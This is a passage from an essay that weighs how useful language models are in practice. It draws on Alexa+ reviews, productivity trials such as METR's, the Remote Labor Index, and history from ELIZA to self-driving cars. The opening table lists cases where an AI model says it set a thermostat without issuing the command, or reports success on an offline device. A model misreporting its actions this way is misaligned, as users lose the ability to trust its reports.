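| Missing command | The model says it has set the temperature but never issued the command | No |
| Misread result | The thermostat is offline and the model reports success | No |

Function calling therefore let models turn words into actions, but it didn't ensure that they chose the right action. Asking users to confirm each command would catch many wrong values, but people would soon tire of doing so every time they switched on a light.

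An agent repeats these steps, usually with thoughts in between as in ReAct, and uses each result to choose its next command. Longer tasks give it more chances to go wrong, and in 2025 agents still did poorly on many of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said most multi-step agents were 30 to 60 percent accurate and hoped Amazon's own web-browsing agent would reach 90 percent, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon’s Alexa+ Rolled Out to 100,000 Users, CEO Andy Jassy Reveals*.

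Software agents improved fastest, and by December 2026 they were often finishing day-long tasks. Yao and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that combining their loop with reinforcement learning would produce stronger agents. Developers did this using programming tasks that software can check.

### Alexa gets its language model

Marcus's original example has since had a real test. Amazon (2023) promised an Alexa built on a large language model, which would turn up the heat when someone said "I'm cold" and set up a morning routine, including coffee, from one spoken request. Amazon announced the product, Alexa+, in February 2025. According to *Amazon’s Next-Gen Voice Assistant*, it runs on Anthropic's Claude and other models and can use websites for tasks such as booking a repair service.

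Amazon released Alexa+ slowly. It had 100,000 users in spring 2025 and more than a million by June, when Amazon had sold about 600 million Alexa devices. Amazon opened it to everyone in the United States in early February 2026 (Modern Retail, 2026), a little over three years after Marcus's post.

Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025) is the most detailed account of living with Alexa+. The reviewer, Dan Wroclawski, could ask for "the light over the sink" without remembering its official name, and when he remarked that the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the fan. It understood his five-year-old son almost every time, despite the "ums" and repeated words that the old Alexa couldn't handle. Prasad and Katz had expected that kind of progress to require a machine with senses, but Alexa+ learned to follow untidy speech without exploring the world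 in a robot body.

Its actions were less consistent. Alexa+ booked a table at an Italian restaurant without trouble, but when Wroclawski ordered an Uber, it got both the pickup address and the destination wrong. When he then asked for his home address, it answered correctly. This is the "wrong value" failure, which a format check would not catch. Alexa+ also failed for weeks to recognize a motorized curtain that Apple's much simpler Siri could open.

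Other reviewers were harsher. Kevin Roose of The New York Times, quoted by 9to5Mac, found Alexa+ "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks" and too unreliable to recommend. The Verge reached a similar conclusion in its 2025 test, writing in a passage quoted by Futurism's Tangermann that language models "aren't designed to be predictable" and that people want predictability when controlling a home. These were early versions, but complaints continued after the wider release. In November 2026 a German reviewer with many Echo devices switched Alexa+ off after a week, writing in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* that Amazon had made Alexa smarter but spoiled what used to work. A month earlier, Alexa+ had repeated the syllable "la" to some users for minutes at a time, a bug that Amazon said affected only a few, according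 to PCWPlus' *Percekig csak lalalázott az Alexa, az Amazon már javítja a hibát*.

Neither reviews of single homes nor usage figures can establish a failure rate. Tom's Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI* reported in January 2026 that people used Alexa+ two to three times as often as the old Alexa. That suggests many found it worth talking to, though repeated attempts at a failed command also add to the count. A much larger figure, 350 million users within a year, is for Alexa for Shopping, the assistant on Amazon's store formerly named Rufus (CX Dive, 2026), so it is not evidence about the home assistant.

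Marcus's fifth reason no longer holds, since people in ordinary homes can now make bookings, set up routines and control their lights by talking to Alexa+. His first has held up much better. He predicted that an assistant with a broader range and more errors would lose people's trust, and Alexa+ did lose the trust of some long-standing users. Amazon accepted that risk, along with the risks to its brand that he thought would deter it.

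Google's solution was to separate the two kinds of work. Gizmodo's *Voice Assistants Are Begging for a Do-Over* reported in autumn 2025 that Google's new home assistant would use a simpler model for lights and timers and a more advanced one for open conversation. Anish Kattukaran, the product chief for Google's home devices, said that simple commands have to "work 10 out of 10 times". The 90 percent accuracy that Jassy hoped for would be a great achievement for an agent that books repairs on unfamiliar websites. But in a household that gives 20 simple commands a day, it would mean two failures daily, making the assistant less reliable than a wall switch.

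## What trials and usage showed about everyday usefulness

Like many other companies, Amazon left the new models out of its products. By autumn 2022, businesses had been able to buy access to GPT-3 for about two years, yet few products that ordinary people used depended on it. The main exception was GitHub Copilot, which ran on a descendant of GPT-3 and suggested code to programmers as they typed.

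Businesses used GPT‑3, but most uses were modest. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) counted more than 300 applications and an output of 4.5 billion words a day. In December 2022, nostalgebraist's *gpt-4 prediction* listed marketing copy, web pages written to rank well in search results, training data for smaller programs, and some help with coding.

Critics thought the models lacked ability. Vattani told BigDATAwire in 2021 that GPT-3 was "probably less intelligent than a three-year-old" and had become too big for any small company to run. nostalgebraist thought the larger obstacle was that nobody knew how to bring out the ability the models had, and compared OpenAI to a company that had discovered nuclear fission and was selling it through a control panel with thousands of mysterious knobs. Every setting would build some reactor, and customers had to pay to find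 out which ones were useful.

In 2022, OpenAI twice came close to testing whether everyday usefulness required a more capable model, as the critics' arguments implied, or just an easier way to use the same model, as nostalgebraist's implied.

### The same model, easier to direct

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, the default for its customers. OpenAI's evaluators preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so on the requests tested, being easier to direct mattered more than being over 100 times larger.

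The test used requests from customers who had supplied no training data. Ouyang and colleagues compared every model with the same baseline, a large GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written answers but not yet trained by reinforcement learning. The small InstructGPT beat this baseline more often than the original GPT-3 did. Customers had written these requests for an early InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the comparison with requests written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

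The InstructGPT team also tried to help GPT-3 with a better prompt. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an introduction to place before a customer's request, and the team used the best one. This lowered InstructGPT's win rate against a GPT-3 model of the same size from 85 to 71 percent. If experts could close only part of the gap in an hour, an ordinary customer had little chance of closing it by writing a better prompt.

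The tuning slightly lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, until the researchers mixed some of the original text prediction back into the training. Evaluators liked the tuned models about equally with or without this correction, which suggests that GPT-3's main problem was not a lack of ability.

The evidence is limited, partly because the evaluators were contractors who had to guess what each customer wanted, and pairs of them agreed on which answer was better only about 73 percent of the time. People can also prefer an answer that is wrong. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT still made something up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

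The contractors also sorted the requests by type, which gave an early picture of what customers wanted from a language model.

| Request | Share |
|---|---|
| Write something new | 45.6% |
| Answer a general question | 12.4% |
| Brainstorm | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewrite a text | 6.6% |
| Summarize | 4.2% |
| Classify | 3.5% |
| Answer a question about a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extract information | 1.9% |
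| Other | 3.5% |

Researchers had mostly tested models on classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 percent of users' requests. Public test collections favored these tasks because a program can mark the answers. To see how much this mismatch mattered, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two such collections. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT to one of the resulting models 78 percent of the time and to the other 79 percent of the time.

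Nostalgebraist called GPT-3 disappointing because it did no better than BERT on SuperGLUE, which tests work that few of these customers asked for. But Vattani's work was detecting mentions of a brand, which is classification, so InstructGPT's success at writing and brainstorming did not resolve his complaint.

### What the chat window added

ChatGPT was a second test, because OpenAI released it without a big advance in the underlying model. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Leike said that the same basic models had been available to customers for almost a year before its release. His colleague John Schulman said that ChatGPT and the earlier models did not differ much on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable".

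Much of the difference came from the conversational format. Each time the user writes something, the software sends the model the conversation so far, and the model continues it. A user who asks for a letter of complaint and gets one that is too angry can reply "politer, and half as long" without working out what was wrong with the original request. A GPT-3 user would usually have gone back and rewritten the prompt. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to admit mistakes and challenge false premises, which people do in conversation but seldom on web pages.

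The bank UBS estimated from web-traffic data that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users about two months after its launch, and called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*).

This supports the view that access had been the obstacle, but ChatGPT introduced other changes along with the chat format. It was free, and anyone could use it in a browser without writing software. Nobody knows how many people would have used it if it had cost money, or how many would have used a free GPT-3 without the chat format.

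OpenAI's own restrictions may also have kept customers from releasing some products. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in early 2023 that he had expected a customer to build a good chatbot first and had urged customers to do so. But for a long time OpenAI had forbidden many open-ended chatbots and had reviewed customers' applications before they went live.

nostalgebraist was not impressed by ChatGPT either. Human feedback trains a model to play an imaginary assistant, and if a user asks the assistant what it can do, it improvises an answer. A novice finds this easier than a panel of knobs, but an employee of an ordinary company who wants to do an ordinary job, and fails on the first try, is no closer to knowing why. *gpt-4 prediction* therefore forecast that for at least a year businesses would use GPT-4 for the same kinds of work as GPT-3, and in roughly the same amounts.

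According to the post, this forecast and OpenAI's forecast of rapidly growing revenue could not both come true. Reuters had reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. In September 2024 CNBC reported that the company expected $3.7 billion that year. Customers' use of the programming interface also grew quickly. In 2021 GPT-3 produced 4.5 billion words a day, or about 4 million tokens a minute. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) records 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 and 6 billion in October 2025. The later totals may include text that customers sent in, but that could explain only a small part of the increase.

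nostalgebraist was therefore wrong about the amount of use. The forecast about the kind of use did better. Its examples of something fundamentally new were a service that writes publishable novels and one that does everything expected of a junior software engineer, and GPT-4 did neither in its first year.

### An empty box

In October 2023 the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued in *Unbundling AI* that the chat window would be a problem even if the model's answers were always right. A user who opens ChatGPT sees an empty box that will accept any request, and has to work out what to type.

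Evans compares a chatbot to Excel, whose blank grid can also do almost anything. Excel now opens with templates, such as budgets and invoices, which the user can keep changing while watching the result. With a chatbot, the user types a request, waits, and tries again if the result is wrong. Evans likens this to the game Battleship, in which players call out squares and find out whether they have hit anything.

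People can learn which requests work, but Evans thought this defeated the purpose, because a system that needs a manual of special phrases is like the command lines people had to memorize before computers had buttons and menus. He expected other companies to learn the phrases and sell separate tools that put them behind buttons, just as a small business can manage its invoices in Excel but may prefer to buy accounting software.

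His argument also partly explains what happened to voice assistants. Users could say anything to Alexa, but it could answer only the few dozen kinds of question that someone had built answers for by hand. Language models removed that limit, but users still had to know what to ask.

Companies building such tools had more practical difficulties. Reiter (2023), a computer scientist who specializes in software that writes text, considered using GPT-4 to take pizza orders. He thought each order would cost more than one taken by a call center, and that customers would wait a long time for replies. He also warned that having a person check and edit the model's output was harder to arrange than advocates of this approach assumed.

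The cost objection did not last long. In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a small model priced at 15 cents per million input tokens, 1/200 of GPT-4's original price. The problem of checking answers has lasted much longer because it depends on how often a model is wrong and how hard its mistakes are to spot.

### The first trials

By the time Evans wrote, economists and software companies had begun to measure what people gained from language models at work. In all the early trials, someone other than the user had already decided what the model was for, so the trials did not address the empty-box problem.

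Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as they could, and gave a randomly chosen group access to Copilot. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 56 percent. With so few people, the true saving could have been from about 21 to 89 percent. Some of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

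The task suited Copilot because a web server is a standard exercise with many examples online, and the programmers had no existing code to understand or avoid breaking. Copilot also makes suggestions without being asked, so its users did not have to write prompts.

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) tested ChatGPT with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers. Each did two short writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. The researchers introduced a randomly chosen half to ChatGPT before the second task. On that task, this group took 40 percent less time than the others, and its work was rated 18 percent higher by experienced professionals who did not know which participants had used ChatGPT. The weaker writers gained the most from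 using it.

Most of the people who used ChatGPT said they had submitted its text without editing it. That was sensible in a trial where mistakes had no consequences for them and the task required no knowledge of a particular company or client. At work they might have needed to check the text, which would use up some of the time saved. But many of them evidently found ChatGPT useful, since two weeks later the people who had tried it were twice as likely as the others to be using it in their real jobs.

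*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents doing their normal jobs for a software company. The company gave 1,636 of them a tool that suggested replies during their chats with customers, which they could use, change or ignore. It introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, since the company may have chosen the order for its own reasons, but the study covered far more people and work.

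Agents with the tool resolved 14 percent more problems per hour. The newest and least skilled agents improved by 34 percent, and the most experienced hardly improved at all. The researchers attribute this to the tool having learned from past conversations what the best agents say and suggesting it to everyone else. This helps novices a lot, but the advice experts get is mostly similar to their own.

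The company introduced the tool mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, using a model from the GPT-3 family with further training on customer service. So while critics were asking why nobody had a use for GPT-3, a version of it was already suggesting replies to more than 1,600 people at work. This took no new ability in the underlying model, but somebody had to choose a suitable job, adapt the model to it, and leave a person in charge of each reply. Reiter's pizza system would have replaced that person, which requires a much more reliable model.

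Saving a large share of the time spent on one task may save only a small share of a worker's week. If a manager spends 5 hours of a 40-hour week on the kind of writing that Noy and Zhang tested, saving 40 percent of that time frees 2 hours, or 5 percent of the week.

### Programmers who were slower and did not notice

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with highly experienced workers rather than new support agents. METR recruited 16 programmers to work on large, established software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI. When they could, most used the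 code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

The programmers in the trial took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of nearly 40 percent.

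Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, and reading the model's output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. They also knew many things about their projects that nobody had written down, so the model could not use that knowledge.

The table gives all four results in the same unit. Resolving 14 percent more problems per hour means spending about 12 percent less time on each.

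| Trial | People | Work | Time per task with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelance programmers | A small web server | 56% less |
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | Short documents | 40% less |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,179 support agents, 1,636 of them with the tool | Customers' problems, by chat | 12% less |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 expert programmers | Tasks in their own projects | 19% more |

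METR's result fits the pattern within the other results, even though it appears to contradict them. The support tool helped novices much more than experts, and METR's programmers knew their software very well after working on it for five years. The trial was also small, so the true slowdown could have been anywhere from close to zero to close to 40 percent, and many of the programmers were new to Cursor.

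Most figures for the time AI saves come from surveys that ask people to estimate it, and these estimates can be wrong in either direction. METR's programmers overestimated AI's benefit by about 39 percentage points on work they had just done, while participants in the Copilot trial estimated a gain of 35 percent, well below the saving the researchers measured. Such surveys are therefore a poor guide to how much faster people work, though they are a fair guide to whether people like a tool.

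METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for half of their tasks, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had kept certain tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. METR described these problems in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

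For example, a hypothetical programmer has ten equally long tasks. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, saving 25 percent overall. If the programmer keeps those five out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving.

Even with this distortion, the returning programmers now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits 4 percent less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, and by more than the trial could show, but that its data were weak evidence of how much. The tools have improved considerably since, so neither trial describes programming in December 2026, but the 2025 result is still evidence that impressions can be far from measurements.

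### Popularity, and what people ask for

Meanwhile, the number of users kept growing. The table combines the first estimate, which Hu reported, with OpenAI's own announcements, taken from Willison, CTV News and the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

| Date | Users |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | 100 million a month (estimate) |
| November 2023 | 100 million a week |
| October 2025 | Over 800 million a week |
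| Late February 2026 | 900 million a week |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion a week |

OpenAI also said in 2026 that more than two million businesses used its models.

*How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, gives the best account of what people do with a chatbot. Software sorted a large sample of messages by subject, so no researcher had to read them. Nearly 80 percent of conversations involved practical guidance (such as exercise advice or homework help), looking for information, or writing. Programming accounted for only about 4 percent of messages. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. The study left out business accounts and customers' own software, so it understates professional use.

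These results suggest that the empty box was less of an obstacle than Evans feared. People typed in the kinds of questions they used to ask a search engine, a tutor or a friend. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they supplied, which means that many did have a document in front of them and were working on it step by step. But Evans was right that specialized tools would take over some of the work. Programmers moved to products such as Copilot and Cursor, which partly explains why so little programming appeared in the chat window.

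This popularity shows that hundreds of millions of people find the answers worth having, though most pay nothing for them. It disproves the strongest form of the 2021 complaint, that such models would have few practical uses at all. But the usefulness claim is about dependability in real work, which a count of users doesn't measure. Someone who asks for a recipe once a week and an accountant who relies on the model all day each count as one weekly user, though a wrong answer matters much more in the accountant's work.

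### Whole projects

Time-saving trials come closer to real work, but the person in the trial still does part of it and is responsible for the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whether AI agents can do whole projects alone. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings, data analysis and video games. On average, a project had taken a professional about 29 hours and cost $632. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find its result at least as good as the professional's.

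The best agent managed this on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. Many failures were basic, such as files that would not open, videos that were much too short, or a house whose appearance changed from one picture to the next. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

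For a client, the importance of this rise depends on costs. Suppose the client lets an agent try first and hires a professional only if the result isn't good enough. If $s$ is the agent's success rate, $P$ the professional's fee and $a$ the cost of running the agent and inspecting its work, the client expects to pay

$$a + (1-s)P$$

which is less than $P$ whenever $sP$ is greater than $a$. With a fee of $632 and an invented cost of $80 for each attempt and inspection, the agent has to succeed about 13 percent of the time to be worth trying. At 2.5 percent the client would pay an average of $696 and lose money. At 41.3 percent the average is $451, a saving of 29 percent. In a little over a year, the agents went from a waste of the client's time to a reasonable first attempt, although they still failed on most projects.

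The calculation assumes that the client can recognize a bad result, which is easier for a cartoon than for a structural drawing or a financial model. It also treats all projects alike. An agent could reach 41.3 percent by having about the same chance of success on every project, or by doing nearly all of the audio and data work well and almost none of the architecture. Dhar and colleagues argue that, in evaluation generally, two models with the same average can differ greatly in reliability if one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at trivial ones. A client who knows which kinds of project an agent handles well can save more by sending it only those.

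Of the measures discussed here, the index bears most directly on the usefulness claim, because it covers many kinds of paid work and judges the finished product by a professional's standard. Mazeika and colleagues made the index easier in one respect by leaving out projects that require talking with the client, so the agent never has to discover that its instructions were not what the client wanted. The index is also harsh, because the agent can't ask questions or show a draft, and a result that needs ten minutes of correction counts as a failure just like a file that won't open. A customer support worker who used suggestions from GPT-3 in 2021 could make that correction before the customer saw anything.

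## What earlier technologies suggested

Before 2023, hardly anyone had published measurements of how useful language models were at work, so people often predicted the models' future by arguing from history. Skeptics pointed to the many AI programs since the 1950s that had astonished audiences and then achieved little outside the demonstration. Optimists answered with technologies that had looked just as limited shortly before they succeeded.

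### A therapist made of templates

The oldest precedent for ChatGPT is ELIZA, which held typed conversations by rearranging what the user had just written. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains how his program did it:

1. It scans the user's sentence for words on a list of keywords and picks the one with the highest rank.
2. It tries the templates that belong to that keyword. One of them fits any sentence that contains "you" and ends in "me".
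3. It puts pieces of the sentence into a stock reply, so that "It seems that you hate me" becomes "What makes you think I hate you".
4. If it finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or goes back to something the user said earlier.

ELIZA has no information about hatred. It would handle "It seems that you laminate me" in exactly the same way.

Weizenbaum gave the program the role of a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient, as does all the knowledge and insight the patient attributes to the listener.

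Weizenbaum never promised a machine that understood people. He wrote that he wanted readers to move ELIZA from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios, and *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he did not intend it as a chatbot. Users saw understanding in it anyway. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that they confided in it even after he had explained how it worked, and that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

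ELIZA's effect on its users is good evidence that feeling understood by a machine is no reason to think it understands. But people would have the same feeling with a machine that did understand, so ELIZA discredits that feeling as evidence that GPT-3 understands and leaves open whether it does. ELIZA got no further because someone had to write every keyword and template by hand, and the program could not learn from its conversations.

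### Crude oil and maritime piglets

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. A typical translation was "The quality of crude oil is determined by calory content." American government agencies then paid for about a decade of research, until their advisory committee, ALPAC, reviewed the work.

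ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) prints translations of a Russian article on space biology by four newer systems. One turned the guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". Another translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words for cell and tissue also mean cage and fabric. A third gave alternative translations of such words for the reader to choose between, and listed "onion/bow" among the vegetables.

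The committee also cited a test in which people who read raw machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower than people who read human translations, and had 29 percent lower comprehension. When a person had corrected the machine's text first, comprehension was still 13 percent lower. Georgetown had tried correcting its machine output in 1962 and found that this took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

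ALPAC called the early results "deceptively encouraging". With 250 chosen words, a program seldom has to decide between meanings. With a full dictionary, it has to do so constantly. If ten words in a sentence have two possible translations each, there are

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

versions of the sentence, and somebody has to write the rules that pick the right one.

Hutchins (1996) objects in *ALPAC* that the committee compared general systems, two of them still experimental, with a demonstration built to handle a few prepared sentences. The comparison was unfair to the newer systems, but it strengthens the point about demonstrations. The committee's report ended most American funding for some twenty years and convinced the public that machine translation was hopeless. Yet the committee itself wanted research to continue for the sake of science, and it praised computers that helped human translators.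 In one German trial, translators with only ordinary reference works took 66 percent longer than those with a computer-made glossary for the text.

Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation project, told the committee that fully automatic translation would come some day. He thought it required knowledge nobody had yet, because the machine would have to understand what it was translating. Research revived in the 1980s, and Hutchins's *Machine Translation* traces it up to systems that learn from large collections of sentences people have already translated, which removed the need to write rules for cells and cages. By the 2010s hundreds of millions of people were using free translation on the web. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the network design behind every GPT model.

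ALPAC is therefore an awkward precedent for skeptics. It was right about the method and about the next few decades, but another method later made the goal reachable. That method also produced the systems that skeptics cited ALPAC to criticize.

### Blocks, rules and a quiz

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, moved simulated blocks around in response to typed English. In a conversation reproduced in the forum post *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, the user tells SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one it is holding and put it into the box. The program first states its assumption about which block "it" means. In 2019 Boris Katz was still using a similar pronoun to show what voice assistants could not understand.

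Researchers hoped to build more such "microworlds", make them gradually more realistic and join them together. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), argue that this could never have worked, because areas of life such as business and the theater are not self-contained. Each makes sense only to people who already share an everyday world. For example, a program with one microworld for restaurants and another for money still could not tell whether a diner who leaves coins on the table has forgotten them.

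A more practical obstacle was what the mathematician James Lighthill called the "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers every possible group of objects has 1,024 groups to check with ten blocks, and about a trillion with the 40 objects in a small kitchen. Winograd gave up on the approach and began teaching computer science students the philosophy of Martin Heidegger.

The researchers who admired SHRDLU were being reasonable. According to the forum post, they knew how simple the program was, so they took its success as a sign that understanding was simple too. One commenter adds that SHRDLU did understand its blocks. But Winograd had built in that understanding by hand, and nobody could do the same for the rest of the world.

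In the 1980s companies tried to build useful artificial intelligence for one profession at a time. These programs, called expert systems, stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of "if this, then that" rules. Promoters promised expert advice in any field, and some systems worked. Digital Equipment Corporation used one named XCON to choose the parts for customers' computer orders, and credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and engineers had to change roughly half of them every year as products changed. Engineers building a system for another field had to write its rules from scratch. Most expert systems were never useful enough to justify this work, and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in the late 1980s.

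IBM's Watson relied less on rules. It searched a large store of text for possible answers and chose among them using statistics learned from old questions. In February 2011 it beat the two best players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* by a wide margin, although it answered "Toronto" to a question about American cities. IBM promised to bring it into medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a Watson system to advise cancer doctors and shelved it before it was ready for patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

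Medicine differed from *Jeopardy!* in important ways. Nearly all *Jeopardy!* answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, and a player who is unsure can stay silent. Doctors' notes are messy, patients are seldom alike, the best treatment may be unknown, and a wrong answer could kill someone.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described the pattern before most of these cases had happened. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) found "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" throughout the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 the chess program by Simon and his colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner.

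Dreyfus later adopted a name for the underlying mistake, the "first-step fallacy", from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that an early success is the first step on a path that leads to the goal. Bar-Hillel had seen this in machine translation, where researchers quickly solved most of the problems, but only the easiest ones. If a team solves 90 of 100 problems in a year and each remaining one needs an idea that nobody has, the team's early progress can't be used to predict when it will finish.

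Pointing out the fallacy removes one reason for optimism but does not show that progress will stall, since some first steps do lead to the goal. Dreyfus needed other arguments to show that computers would stall, and Seymour Papert of MIT attacked those in 1968. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert accused him of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none exists. The history of computer chess supports both men. Dreyfus had written that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a program beat him. But no computer defeated the world champion until 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

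Dreyfus had also picked some of the boldest forecasts. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, granted in 1986 that the Dreyfuses' history was "approximately correct" but called it incomplete. He wrote in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986) that he had expected AI to be a difficult scientific problem since 1958.

The best argument against hasty verdicts comes from the Dreyfuses' own history of neural networks, which AI researchers once wrongly dismissed as a dead end. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, simple networks that learned to sort patterns. In 1969 Papert and Marvin Minsky proved that a perceptron with one layer cannot tell whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even unless it is impractically large. They also judged, without proof, that adding layers would be "sterile". Rosenblatt's funding ran out, and by 1970 nearly everyone in AI thought that neural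 networks had no future. But networks with more layers do not have the limitation that Minsky and Papert proved, and every language model in the dispute over GPT is such a network.

The Dreyfuses thought the revival of neural networks in the 1980s was overdue, but wrote that the networks might only be "getting a deserved chance to fail". A network has to generalize as people do, and they suspected that this requires human needs, emotions and a human body. This objection resembles LeCun's and remains unresolved for robots. Their objection to rules, however, supports LeCun's opponents. They argued that people acquire common sense from a vast number of particular cases rather than from a theory, which is a fair description of how a language model learns.

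### Brooks's warning

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, applied these lessons to GPT models in March 2023, days after the release of GPT-4. His essay *What Will Transformers Transform?* lists about 25 earlier ideas that people had taken as signs that human-level intelligence was near, from the search algorithms of the 1960s to Watson and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best players of the board game Go.

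In his view, people mistake performance for competence. Someone who explains a tax rule well can probably explain a related one, and people assume the same of a program, but its competence may end abruptly. In an example from his own work, he asked ChatGPT how to solve a programming problem on a new Mac with an M1 chip, and it wrote several perfect paragraphs that were correct for older Macs but not for his.

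Brooks said that nearly everything on his list had a lasting effect, though seldom the one people first imagined. He expected GPT models to succeed where a person stays "in the loop" to catch mistakes, as readers of machine translations do. He predicted that by 2030 it would be easier to build software that resembles existing software, that any application people could rely on would be strictly limited, and that no viable robots would make serious use of GPT models.

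The prediction about software has come true and now looks too modest. His statement that GPT models "cannot reason" is hard to defend after the mathematical results of 2026. He allowed that original work might come from "some other sort of engine" attached to a GPT, and the added reinforcement learning could count as one. But if it does, his view is close to the component claim and is no longer much of a warning. The prediction about robots has four years left.

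The need for a person in the loop may also be temporary. Brooks cited chess, where he said an expert working with a program plays better than any program alone. That was true for years after 1997, but by 2023 a human partner added little to the best programs.

He also asked whether he was "just pattern matching". He had been right to discount each earlier wave of excitement, and he might be discounting this one out of habit.

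### Self-driving cars, late but running

Brooks drew his main warning from self-driving cars. In 2016 Ford said it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. Neither happened. Argo AI, a self-driving company that Ford had backed, closed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Brooks blamed the "long tail" of unusual situations, such as a mattress on the highway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and expected the same trouble with GPT models.

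A demonstration can't reveal this trouble. American drivers cause roughly one death for every 80 million miles. A car a hundred times deadlier would still complete a 100-mile demonstration without killing anybody 99.99 percent of the time. If deaths occur at random at the human rate, the chance of seeing none in $N$ miles is

$$e^{-N/80{,}000{,}000}$$

If self-driving cars had the same death rate as human drivers, the chance of their driving without a death would fall to 5 percent at about 240 million miles. A company therefore has to drive that far without a death before it has good statistical evidence that its cars' death rate is lower.

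*LLMs, anthropocentric thinking, accuracy, and self-driving*, an essay from early 2023, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from ELIZA. It argues that people credit both ChatGPT and self-driving cars with thinking that isn't there, and predicts that people will gradually find the cars "vastly insufficient to the task at hand".

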